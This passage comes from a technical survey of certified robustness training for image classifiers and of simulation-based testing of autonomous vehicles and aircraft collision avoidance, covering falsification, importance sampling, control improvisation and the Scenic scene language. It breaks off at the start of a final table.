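Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the new one. De Palma trains the new network to match the teacher's last hidden layer. Melis and colleagues train it to match the teacher's output probabilities on attacked images and leave the interval loss unchanged.

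### Accuracy on CIFAR-10

Researchers report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly, and certified accuracy, the share for which a verifier also proves local robustness. Each cell below gives the two in that order, in percent. Kaulen and colleagues list two settings for each method, and the table's 2026 figures come from the one with the higher certified accuracy.

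| Allowed change | Method | Papers of 2020–2024 | *CTBENCH* | Kaulen and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Interval bounds | 66.8 / 52.9 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 69.2 / 56.0 |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.5 / 54.0 | 67.6 / 57.1 | 76.3 / 60.9 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.2 / 62.8 | 77.9 / 63.6 | 80.2 / 64.4 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.1 / 63.2 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 79.9 / 64.5 |
| 8/255 | Interval bounds | 48.9 / 35.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 51.0 / 35.4 |
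| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.3 / 33.4 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 52.5 / 34.4 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.4 / 35.1 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 54.9 / 35.0 |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.4 / 35.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 54.2 / 35.3 |

Mixing attacks with bounds clearly helps at 2/255. At 8/255, certified accuracy has barely moved since 2021, and the oldest method matches the newest. Much of the progress reported in earlier papers came from tuning the new method carefully and the old ones poorly. When Kaulen and colleagues gave every method 300 training runs and let an optimiser choose the settings, CROWN-IBP at 2/255 beat its originally published results by nearly 5 points in clean accuracy and 7 points in certified accuracy.

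All these figures are somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their results on the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they chose settings on separate images, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method. Repeating the training with different random seeds moved the results by up to about half a point.

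Melis and colleagues' method reached 65.1% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 35.8% at 8/255, with clean accuracy of 79.2% and 53.7%. These are the highest certified accuracies for ReLU networks in their comparison, but they exceed those in the last column by about as much as results vary between seeds.

SortNet, which does not use ReLUs, does better at 8/255, with 54.8% clean and 40.4% certified accuracy, but reaches only 56.9% certified accuracy at 2/255. It is a 1-Lipschitz network, so its outputs cannot change by more than its inputs do. If the right label's score leads by more than twice the allowed input change, no attack within that limit can overturn it, so the proof takes a single forward pass. More compute alone does not seem to be enough for such networks either. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reports that the clean and certified accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks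 both level off with longer training, and that extra training images eventually stop helping unless the network also grows.

### The accuracy given up for a proof

De Palma compared certified networks with their adversarially trained teachers, which have the same architecture. The verifier ran on the first 500 test images, with up to 600 seconds for each.

| Allowed change | Training | Clean | Correct under AutoAttack | Certified |
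|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | Certified, with teacher | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | Adversarial | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | Certified, with teacher | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |

Training for provable robustness lowers clean accuracy by about 7 points at 2/255 and 23 points at 8/255. The best classifiers without protection against attacks score close to 100% on the same images. The adversarially trained networks withstood AutoAttack on 73% of the images at 2/255, so they are probably robust on many more images than the last column shows. The verifier could not prove this in the time allowed.

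On harder images, the certified networks are too inaccurate for most uses. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma's method averaged 28.6% clean accuracy and 14.1% certified accuracy against pixel changes of only 1/255.

### How stable neurons shorten the proof

A trainer can also add a penalty for unstable neurons to the loss. For an unstable ReLU whose input lies between l and u, the triangle relaxation has area −l·u/2, so limits of −2 and 2 give an area of 2. Lowering the neuron's bias by 1 moves the limits to −3 and 1 and cuts the area to 1.5, and lowering it by 2 makes the neuron stable and the area 0. IBP-R combines adversarial training with a penalty on the area of the relaxations. In De Palma's tests at 2/255 it reached 79.6% clean and 60.8% certified accuracy, so this penalty gives most of the benefit of the mixed losses.

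Kaulen and colleagues measured how long α,β-CROWN took per image, with a limit of 1,000 seconds. At 2/255 the average was 7 seconds for networks trained on interval bounds, 27 for CROWN-IBP, 47 for MTL-IBP and 52 for SABR. The more accurate networks took longer to verify, probably because training that relies more on attacks leaves more neurons unstable. At 8/255 all four averages were between 9 and 16 seconds.

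The more accurate networks therefore depend on branch and bound. For the original MTL-IBP network at 2/255, CROWN alone certified 51.4% of the images, and a complete verifier raised this to 63.2%. At 8/255 the gain was less than one percentage point. Verifying the selected SABR networks at 2/255 took 1,585 hours in total. Cutting the time limit to 100 seconds reduced this to 227 hours and hardly changed which settings performed best. Kaulen and colleagues argue that the field should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using longer time limits to certify a few more images.

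### Proofs after retraining

A proof covers one exact set of weights, because its bounds depend on them. Engineers often retrain a network, for instance on counterexamples from simulation. Even a tiny update voids the proof, although the property usually still holds.

After a network is retrained, incremental verification reuses the old search tree, which records which ReLUs the verifier split and in what order. This saves the verifier from working out where to split from scratch. The old splits still cover every case, because each ReLU's input is either negative or at least 0 whatever the weights are. Only the bounds need recomputing, as long as retraining has not added or removed neurons.

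Suppose retraining changes f to

1.1·ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − x1

and the specification is still that the output never exceeds 1.5. The original proof took seven bounds, four of them for the final cases. The verifier can now go straight to those four cases. Their new bounds are 1.2, 1.2, 1 and 1, so the property holds after four bounds instead of seven. If one case had failed, the verifier would have split only that case further.

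Skipping the earlier bounds can save at most about half the work, because a tree with n final cases has only n − 1 earlier ones. Reordering the splits can save far more. The old tree records how much each split improved the bound, so the verifier can drop the useless splits and try the best ones first. In the sum of 30 copies of f from the previous section, a bad order needed about 33,000 times as many cases as a good one. That example is artificial, and the gain on a real network depends on how poor the first order was and how much retraining changed the weights. After a large update, the old tree may split neurons that are now stable, and a fresh search can be faster.

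## From 2018: searching for rare failures in simulation

A proof that a network is locally robust does not show that a car using it will stop in time, which also depends on the camera, the controller, the brakes and the other traffic. The verifiers described so far cannot handle all of these together, so engineers mostly test whole vehicles and robots in simulation. From 2018, several groups developed algorithms that steer these tests towards failures and estimate how often the failures would happen on the road.

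### Why engineers test whole vehicles

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives several reasons for not trying to prove a self-driving car safe. Other drivers can always cause a crash, so the specification would have to exclude crashes that are not the car's fault, and fault is hard to define. For example, whether a car is right to run a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it depends on how much danger this causes other people. Verification also needs a description of every part, but manufacturers increasingly buy hardware and software whose inner workings they cannot see. Even with a full description, the undecidability of hybrid systems would remain an obstacle.

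Testing avoids these problems by treating the vehicle as a black box. The simulator only has to feed inputs to the vehicle's software and record what happens. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists three uses for such tests: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

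### Turning a requirement into a number

Random tests almost never hit a rare failure. A search works better if it can tell a near miss from a comfortably safe run. Engineers therefore write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about behaviour over time, and convert it into a score called robustness. The score is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it does not.

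Suppose a car must always stay more than 5 metres from an obstacle. The score is the smallest value of (distance − 5) during the run. A run with a minimum distance of 12 metres scores 7, one with a minimum of 5.5 metres scores 0.5, and one with a minimum of 3 metres scores −2. Falsification then means minimising the score over all the scenarios the simulator can produce.

Longer requirements follow a few rules:

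- "A and B" takes the smaller of the two scores, and "A or B" takes the larger.
- "Not A" reverses the sign.
- "Always A" takes the smallest score over time, and "eventually A" takes the largest.

Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. At each moment, the score is the larger of (horizontal distance − 500) and (vertical distance − 100), and the score for the run is the smallest of these. A negative score means the aircraft broke the rule. If the worst moment has them 450 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet vertically, the run scores 30, so a search would try small changes to that run to bring the score below zero.

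The example also shows a weakness of the score. When the aircraft are 3,000 feet apart horizontally, the score for that moment is 2,500, whether they are at the same altitude or 2,000 feet apart vertically. Only the larger of the horizontal and vertical numbers counts, so the score doesn't improve when the search brings the aircraft to the same altitude. Engineers can rescale the variables, but they need to know the range of each one in advance. Other researchers have scored each variable separately and let an algorithm choose which score to work on at each step.

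Several tools automate this search. S-TaLiRo, from 2011, uses general optimisation methods such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse scenario to avoid getting stuck. Breach, from Berkeley, also minimises a temporal-logic score. VerifAI, a later Berkeley toolkit, adds a language for describing scenes and several ways of choosing the next test. By 2021 it could also run many simulations in parallel, according to *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Seshia, Torfah and colleagues, 2021).

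### Searching scenes instead of pixels

The emergency braking system described in the first section has a camera whose images contain 1.8 million values each. A search over these values would mostly produce noise that no camera would record. In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) instead searched over three features of the scene: the other car's sideways position, its distance and the brightness of the picture. A program turned each choice of features into an image.

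They also narrowed down where the network's mistakes could matter. The car had radar with a range of 30 metres and relied on the camera only beyond that. Breach first tested the system with an imaginary classifier that was always right, then with one that was always wrong, varying only the car's initial speed and its distance from a stationary car ahead. When the braking system avoided a crash with the first classifier but not with the second, the outcome depended on the real network, so the search concentrated on those cases.

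The real network was AlexNet, an image classifier. On 1,000 generated scenes, it tended to miss cars in the middle of the road and recognise those on either side. Dreossi and colleagues then ran the full system on some of the suspect cases. They scored each run by the smallest distance between the two cars, which can be negative because the simulated car does not stop on impact.

| Initial speed | Initial distance | Position of the other car | Score |
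|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Middle of the road | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Middle of the road | −23.86 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | One side | 9.09 |

Some mistakes were harmless. The braking system avoided a crash from 28 mph and 50 metres away even though the network missed the car. A newer network, Inception-v3, failed to recognise a car less than 5 metres away, but radar covered that distance. High average accuracy did not ensure safety. In another simulator, a network that recognised cows on the road was right on 95% of its validation images, but most of the scenes it misclassified in a search led to a collision with the cow.

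*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) uses the same approach on larger scenes, testing a simulated car that had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. The search could change the positions and angles of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. The search found that the car's neural network failed to detect the cones when the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. An engineer can act on this result more easily than on a list of altered pixels, for instance by adding orange cars to the training data.

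The features also limit what the search can find. If the engineer had not included colour, the search could not have found this failure.

### How many runs, and how many miles

Finding one failure does not tell an engineer how often failures happen. The simplest estimate comes from running N scenarios drawn from normal traffic and counting the share that fail. If the true probability is p, the standard error of this share, relative to p, is the square root of (1 − p)/(Np). For small p, a relative error of δ therefore takes about

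N = 1/(pδ²)

runs. With p = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.1, that is 10⁸ runs. The error depends on the number of failures seen, and an error of 10% takes about 100 failures, each of which takes a million runs to find.

If each run covers ten seconds of driving, 10⁸ runs add up to 32 years of driving. O'Kelly and colleagues built a simulator that could run up to 30 times faster than real time on each processor, so 100 processors at that speed would finish in about four days. Their simulations were about 15 times slower when the car drove by camera, so the same runs would take about two months. They found that a desktop computer might have room for only one copy of the graphics engine but ten copies of the physics, so they built the simulator from separate parts that could run on different machines.

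Real driving is far slower. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as people. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If the probability of a death on each mile is F, the probability of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below F, the cars must drive so far that a fleet with rate F would have only a 5% chance of getting there without a death:

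(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − F), or about 3/F

For F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, this gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating it to within 20% with 95% confidence would require data on (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the death rate for human drivers, that means 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously by 2015. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could be enough to show that the injury rate is acceptable.

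The calculation assumes that nobody knows anything about the car except its mileage, and that the car does not change. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects to the first assumption because no company would put a car on the road without "abundant precautions". It proposes asking instead how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence, but concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove this way and that the result depends heavily on that initial confidence.

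### Making failures more common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correcting for it. Suppose a crash happens only when another car cuts in and then brakes hard, and each of these has a probability of 1 in 1,000, independently of the other. The crash probability is 10⁻⁶. Now raise both probabilities to 1/2 in the simulator. A quarter of the runs end in a crash, and each crash gets the weight

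(0.001/0.5) × (0.001/0.5) = 4 × 10⁻⁶

which is how much less likely it is in normal traffic. The average is 1/4 × 4 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁶, the correct answer. An error of 10% now takes about 300 runs instead of 10⁸.

In a real simulator, nobody knows in advance which events to make more common. The ideal would be to simulate only failures, in proportion to how often each occurs in normal traffic. Every weight would then equal p, and a single run would give the exact answer, but building this distribution requires already knowing p. The cross-entropy method approaches it in steps:

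1. Draw a batch of scenarios, starting from normal traffic.
2. Simulate them and pick out the most dangerous, such as the worst 1%.
3. Shift the distribution towards these scenarios, giving more weight to those that are common in normal traffic.
4. Repeat with the new distribution, then draw a final batch and use its weights to estimate p.

O'Kelly and colleagues used this method on a car driving about 2 kilometres of a simulated Californian highway with five other cars. They trained the other drivers to imitate people in public traffic recordings. The method could change about 500 numbers that set the cars' starting positions and speeds and the drivers' behaviour. Each run's safety score was its shortest time to collision. The learned traffic boxed the car in, and the vehicles behind it drove 20% faster than normal.

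The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as the same number of ordinary runs, a modest gain that does not account for the runs used in learning. For a car that used laser sensors instead of a camera, learning took 500,000 runs and the final estimate took another 100,000. At the rarest threshold tested, with a probability of about 10⁻⁵, the estimate had a standard error of 8.9 × 10⁻⁶. By the formula above, 600,000 ordinary runs would have given a standard error of about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The method needs fewer runs than ordinary simulation when failures are rarer than this or learning is shorter. For the camera-driven car, learning took only 20,000 runs.

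### The most likely failure

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. A report full of implausible failures, such as crashes with oncoming cars that swerve at the last moment, would not help a car's designers.

The search works as a game in which the player controls the random events in the simulation. At each step, the player scores the logarithm of the probability of what just happened, so the total reflects how likely the whole sequence is. Ending in a failure earns a bonus, and ending without one brings a penalty that grows with the distance by which the vehicles missed each other. The player is Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that uses most of its runs on sequences that have scored well so far but keeps trying sequences it has tried less often.

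Researchers tested prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes the ACAS Xu networks. The Federal Aviation Administration supplied the software as a compiled program, so they could not see its internal state. The search therefore chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator, because the same seeds always reproduce the same run. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that choosing seeds also avoids having to control the sensor, aircraft and pilot models one by one.

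In 100 encounters between two aircraft, the search found 18 near mid-air collisions, defined as coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In one of them, ACAS X issued an instruction to one pilot to climb, but the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilot took to respond, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. The instruction to reverse came too late. Lee and colleagues reported such cases to the development team. In other simulation studies, near mid-air collisions were still 17% to 54% rarer with ACAS X than with the system it replaced.

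The other 82 encounters are harder to interpret, because a near collision may have been impossible or the search may have missed one. The most likely failure may also account for little of the total risk. If one failure sequence has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 others have a probability of 10⁻⁹ each, the others are together ten times as likely.

A variant of the method runs the new system and an older one side by side with the same seeds and looks for cases where only the new one fails. Engineers can use it to check whether an update has made anything worse.

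### Training the other traffic

Importance sampling becomes harder as scenarios get longer, because the weights multiply over time. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that it needs roughly e^D samples, where D measures how far the simulated distribution is from the ideal one. If each independent step adds 0.1 to D, a 100-step scenario needs about 22,000 samples and a 200-step scenario needs about 485 million.

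In 2023 Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, changed the simulated traffic only at critical moments. The surrounding cars normally drive as people do in recorded traffic. When a crash becomes possible, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening car makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. All other steps have an importance weight of 1, so they leave the product of the weights unchanged.

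Feng and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's behaviour to increase a reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to improve the network because nearly every moment of driving is uneventful and so few moments were informative. They deleted the non-critical moments from the training data and joined the critical ones. In one experiment this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and training then worked. They derived the reward from the variance of the crash-rate estimate, so a higher reward means that fewer tests are needed. They also had to collect the training runs with a fixed driving policy, because a network that learned from its own runs underestimated the crash rate.

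The table shows how many tests they needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence.

| Scenario | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |

The first row can be checked by hand. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence takes (1.645/0.3)², or about 30, crashes. The crash probability was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per test, so ordinary traffic needs about 190 million tests. Without further training, the same trained traffic also gave an accurate estimate for a second driving model, about 1,000 times faster than ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues report speed-ups of around 100,000 times for a real car driven among simulated traffic on two test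 tracks.

### When the estimate is wrong

An estimate can look precise but be badly wrong if it misses one kind of crash. In the cutting-in example, suppose a crash can also happen when an object falls from a truck, with no car cutting in or braking hard. If this also has a probability of about 10⁻⁶, the true crash probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁶. The altered simulator makes cutting in and braking common but leaves falling objects as rare as before, so 300 runs will almost certainly not include one. The estimate will then be about 10⁻⁶, half the true value, with an apparent error of 10%.

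O'Kelly and colleagues' results may contain an error of this kind. For the camera-driven car, the cross-entropy estimates were 33% to 56% lower than those from ordinary sampling at all four thresholds. The ordinary estimates were noisy, and the four thresholds share the same runs, so the difference could be due to chance. O'Kelly and colleagues had limited how far the method could move away from normal traffic, partly to keep the weights stable.

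Feng and colleagues checked for this problem by running 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic. Within the precision of the tests, the weighted results from the trained traffic matched the ordinary results for the overall crash rate, the types of crash and the speed at impact. A check this large is possible only where ordinary simulation is fast enough that the shortcut isn't needed. For harder cases, theory helps only a little. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) shows that the average squared error of an importance-sampling estimate can be infinite even when the number of samples that Chatterjee and Diaconis require is finite, because a few enormous weights dominate the squared error. The measure D reduces their influence, but part of the guaranteed error then shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving that part takes 16 times as many.

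Searches for single failures tend to converge on one, such as the most severe, and leave the rest unexplored. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this weakness and proposes estimating the whole distribution of failures instead. Engineers can also reward a search for trying new kinds of scenario, or use samplers that spread their tests evenly and ignore earlier results. In VerifAI, such samplers suit users who want varied failures, while samplers that learn from earlier runs quickly find many similar ones.

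Even a perfect search measures failure rates only in the simulated world. If real drivers brake hard ten times as often as the simulated ones, and hard braking causes the crashes, the true rate is about ten times the estimate, however many runs the computer completes. The match that Feng and colleagues found does not rule out such an error, because both sets of tests used the same traffic model. Their simulations also varied only the road layout and the other vehicles, leaving out factors such as weather. O'Kelly and colleagues' recordings of human drivers could not show how people behave around self-driving cars.

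Small choices in the simulator can also change which failures appear. O'Kelly and colleagues measured the time to collision from the centre of the car. A car's sides are closer to its centre than its front and back are, so sideswipes counted as more dangerous than head-on or rear-end collisions and appeared often in the results.

Researchers can test a simulator by comparing it with recordings of real traffic. Earlier researchers had done this for the type of driver model that O'Kelly and colleagues used, and found realistic speeds, accelerations, lane changes and hard braking. This is good evidence that the model is realistic for ordinary driving, but recordings contain few crashes to compare with. Learned world models, networks trained to predict how a scene will develop, have the same problem. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation*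 (2026) counts methods that use them among the promising recent approaches to highway driving, but notes that critical events are rare and expensive to record. A world model trained on ordinary traffic is therefore likely to be least reliable just before a crash.

O'Kelly and colleagues reply that the search is useful even when the traffic model is inaccurate, because it still finds dangerous scenarios that engineers can examine. Engineers can also replay these scenarios with a real car, as *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) did with scenarios from VerifAI. Replaying a failure can confirm that it is real, but it cannot reveal failures that the simulator cannot produce.

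## From 2019: generating scenes and training data under constraints

When a search in simulation finds a failure, engineers usually want to retrain the network on more examples of the same kind. They need a program that can generate many such examples, and a poorly designed one produces useless data. *Scenic* (Fremont, Yue and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of placing 12 cars on a road at random, where some would face sideways and others would overlap. Removing the impossible scenes would not make the rest resemble real traffic, and a network would learn very little from a program that drew the same realistic traffic jam every time.

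### Control improvisation

Control improvisation combines these demands in one definition. It began with music, as a way to generate variations on a jazz melody. Fremont, Donzé and colleagues (2014), in *Control Improvisation*, set an upper limit on how often any one output may appear, and a longer paper with the same title by Fremont, Donzé and Seshia (2017) added a lower limit. Outputs are strings of symbols, which can stand for notes, test inputs or a robot's moves. Let I be the set of legal strings and A the legal strings that are similar enough to a reference. An improviser is a randomised program that meets three conditions:

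- Hard constraint: every output is in I.
- Soft constraint: the output is in A with probability at least 1 − ε.
- Randomness: each string in I appears with probability at least λ and at most ρ.

Suppose a program generates variations on 001, each a string of three binary digits with no two 1s in a row. The legal strings are 000, 001, 010, 100 and 101. A string counts as similar if it differs from 001 in at most one digit, which leaves 000, 001 and 101. Let ρ = 1/4 and λ = 0. If ε = 0, the program may use only the three similar strings. Each can have probability at most 1/4, so their probabilities add up to at most 3/4 and no improviser exists. If ε = 1/4, the program can give the three similar strings probability 1/4 each and the other two 1/8 each.

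An improviser exists exactly when the two sets have suitable sizes:

1/ρ ≤ |I| ≤ 1/λ, |A| ≥ (1 − ε)/ρ, |I| − |A| ≤ ε/λ

With ε = 1/4 and ρ = 1/4, the example passes even if λ rises to 1/8. Whenever an improviser exists, there is a simple one that tosses a weighted coin to choose between A and the other legal strings, then picks a string uniformly at random from the chosen set. The problem therefore reduces to counting the strings in each set and sampling uniformly from them.

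### Counting and sampling

The difficulty of counting depends on how the engineer writes the constraints. A deterministic finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and tracks only its current state, which is one of a fixed number of states. To rule out two 1s in a row, it only has to record whether the last digit was a 1. A program can count the legal strings by working out how many legal endings each state has. In the three-digit example, three legal strings start with 0 and two start with 1. A sampler that picks 0 first with probability 3/5, and chooses the later digits the same way, produces each of the five strings with probability 1/5. There are about 9 × 10^20 legal strings of 100 digits, but counting them takes only about a hundred additions.

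Fremont, Donzé and Seshia proved that control improvisation takes polynomial time when deterministic automata describe both constraints. The same is true when an unambiguous grammar, which can derive each string in only one way, replaces one of the automata. Such grammars can describe many file formats, so this case is useful for testing software.

The problem becomes #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, with nondeterministic automata, general grammars, Boolean formulas or two unambiguous grammars. In a nondeterministic automaton, for example, several paths can accept the same string, so counting paths counts some strings more than once. The hardness proof uses the case with no soft constraint, ρ = 1/N and λ = 0, where an improviser exists exactly when there are at least N legal strings. A fast test for whether an improviser exists would therefore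 give the exact number of legal strings after trying a modest number of values of N.

For Boolean formulas, the two tasks are called model counting and constrained sampling. Setting both λ and ρ to 1/|I| turns control improvisation into even sampling, which chip testers already use. SAT solvers can do both tasks approximately by adding random parity conditions, each removing about half of the solutions, until few enough remain to list. In the example, the condition that the first and third digits are equal leaves three solutions, 000, 010 and 101. Doubling three gives an estimate of 6, close to the true count of 5. Repeating this with other random conditions makes the estimate more reliable, and picking one of the remaining solutions at random gives a nearly even sample.

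Later versions cover generators that must react to their surroundings. *Reactive Control Improvisation* (2018) requires the three conditions to hold whatever an opponent does. *Entropy-Guided Control Improvisation* (2021) adds random events and measures variety by entropy. *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation* (2022) adds a limit on the expected cost of an output.

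### Scenic

A road scene consists of positions, angles and colours, which are awkward to write as strings. Scenic, a programming language from Berkeley, describes such scenes directly. This program uses the notation of the first version:

```
ego = Car
other = Car offset by (-5, 5) @ (10, 30), with viewAngle 30 deg
require other can see ego
```

The first line places the car carrying the camera at a random point on the road, facing the direction of traffic. The second places another car 10 to 30 metres ahead and up to 5 metres to either side, and gives it a 30-degree field of view. The third keeps only scenes in which the camera car lies within that field, so the other car is roughly facing the camera. By default, Scenic also requires objects to stay inside the map, be visible to the camera and not overlap.

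A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes, and a simulator turns each sampled scene into an image. Scenic discards every scene that breaks a requirement and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the program requires x > 0.5, x becomes uniform between 0.5 and 1.

An engineer can also write a soft requirement, which Scenic enforces only with a chosen probability p. Fremont and colleagues state that the condition then holds in at least a share p of scenes. This is true if the sampler decides once per finished scene whether to enforce the requirement, but not if it decides again at every attempt, as their formal definition implies. Suppose p is 0.5 and 10 of every 100 random scenes meet the condition. A sampler that decides at every attempt accepts those 10 and about 45 of the other 90, so the condition holds in only about 18% of the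 finished scenes.

Scenic finds legal scenes by rejection sampling, which means drawing scenes until one meets every requirement. This gives exactly the right distribution but can take many attempts, and it never ends if the requirements contradict each other. Scenic therefore first removes positions that cannot work:

- The centre of a car 2 metres wide must be at least 1 metre from the edge of the road.
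- If two cars must face opposite ways within 30 metres of each other, the sampler can skip any stretch of road with no oncoming lane that close.
- If a group of cars needs three lanes, the sampler can skip narrower roads, except near another road that could hold some of the cars.

Each rule removes only positions that would have failed anyway, so the distribution stays the same. Fremont and colleagues report that this pruning could cut the number of samples by a factor of three or more. All the reasonable scenarios they tried took at most several hundred attempts, or a few seconds, per scene. This is partly because a Scenic program cannot branch on a random value, which lets Scenic analyse the geometry before sampling.

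Whether a scene is legal also depends on the map. The team used the video game Grand Theft Auto V as the simulator and reconstructed its roads from an overhead picture. The resulting map was imperfect, so some cars ended up on pavements, and the team removed those images by hand.

A longer paper by Fremont and colleagues (2020) added scenes that change over time, in which cars follow programmed behaviours. Some requirements then fail only during the simulation, which wastes the run. A fourth pruning rule avoids some of this waste by limiting where cars can start. For example, a car that must reach a junction within 10 seconds at no more than 15 metres per second has to start within 150 metres of it. In one test, a self-driving program turned right at a junction while another car ran a red light. With the same Scenic code, the program's car came within 5 metres of the other car in about 21%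 of 2,000 runs on one map and 17% on another.

Two later projects extend this kind of sampling. *3D Environment Modeling for Falsification and Beyond with Scenic 3.0* (2023) adds three-dimensional shapes and checks whether one object hides another, but leaves pruning in three dimensions to future work. *Sceniris* (2025) draws and checks many scenes in parallel. Most of the scene generators it is compared with also use rejection sampling, but they generate one scene at a time.

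### Adding counterexamples to the training set

Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, tested whether a network learns more from images it gets wrong than from altered copies of existing images. They used squeezeDet, a network that finds cars in road images, and a generator that pasted pictures of cars onto road backgrounds. Fourteen numbers, including the cars' positions and the brightness, controlled each image. Because the generator placed each car, every image came with a correct label.

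They trained the network on 1,500 images. On 750 new images from the same generator, its precision (the share of reported cars that were real) was 98.5% and its recall (the share of real cars that it reported) was 98.4%. They then searched the generator's settings for images on which precision or recall fell below 75%, and added 750 of these counterexamples to the training set. The table shows results on a separate mixed set of counterexamples.

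| Images added | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 76.3% |
| Cropped, flipped and blurred training images | 69.9% | 81.4% |
| 750 counterexamples from random sampling | 77.0% | 88.2% |
| 750 counterexamples from evenly spread sampling | 79.8% | 88.3% |
| 250 counterexamples chosen with error tables | 76.6% | 88.1% |

Some of the gain over the first row comes from the test design, because the test images are ones that the original network got wrong and almost any other network would do better on them. The comparison with altered copies is fairer, and the counterexamples led by 7 to 10 points in it. But the experiment did not include a comparison with 750 ordinary new images from the generator, so some of that lead may come from new images in general.

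An error table lists the features of each failure, such as the car model, background and brightness. White Porsches, yellow Corvettes and light green Fiats appeared most often, as did cluttered backgrounds such as a narrow forest bridge. Sampling around these patterns produced 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, against 103 with random sampling. When added to the training data, counterexamples found this way gave nearly the same accuracy as randomly sampled ones with a third as many images.

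Repeating the process made failures harder to find. The first round of search took about 6 hours, the second 14 and the third 26, and the team stopped the fourth after more than 50. They read the growing time as an informal sign of increasing assurance, but that assurance covers only images this generator can make. The failures that remained were no milder. The network searched in the third round had a precision of 53% on the counterexamples found in that round. Accuracy on the ordinary test images stayed above 98% throughout. Dreossi and colleagues later built the loop into their VerifAI toolkit.

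### Replacing part of the training set

Adding images also lengthens training, so Fremont and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed in their Scenic experiments. They started with 5,000 game images captured while the game's AI drove around, and replaced 250 of them with Scenic images in which one car partly hides another. Averaged over eight training runs, precision on such scenes rose from 62.8% to 68.9%. Recall rose from 65.7% to 67.3%, which is less than the variation between runs. Results on ordinary scenes did not change.

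The effect on recall was clearer when both kinds of image came from Scenic. A network trained on 1,000 images of general two-car scenes found 82.1% of the cars in scenes where one car overlapped the other. Replacing 10%, 20% or 30% of the training images with images of overlapping cars raised this to 86.9%, 89.7% and 90.1%.

Scenic can also help engineers find out why a network failed. Fremont and colleagues took an image of one car that their network had reported as three, and wrote variants of the scene that changed only some features. Changing the car's model and colour raised precision from 33% to 80%, while changing only the background raised it to 51%. Further variants suggested that the car's closeness to the camera and the viewing angle also mattered. The team then replaced 400 of the network's 4,000 training images and tested it on general scenes.

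| Replacement images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
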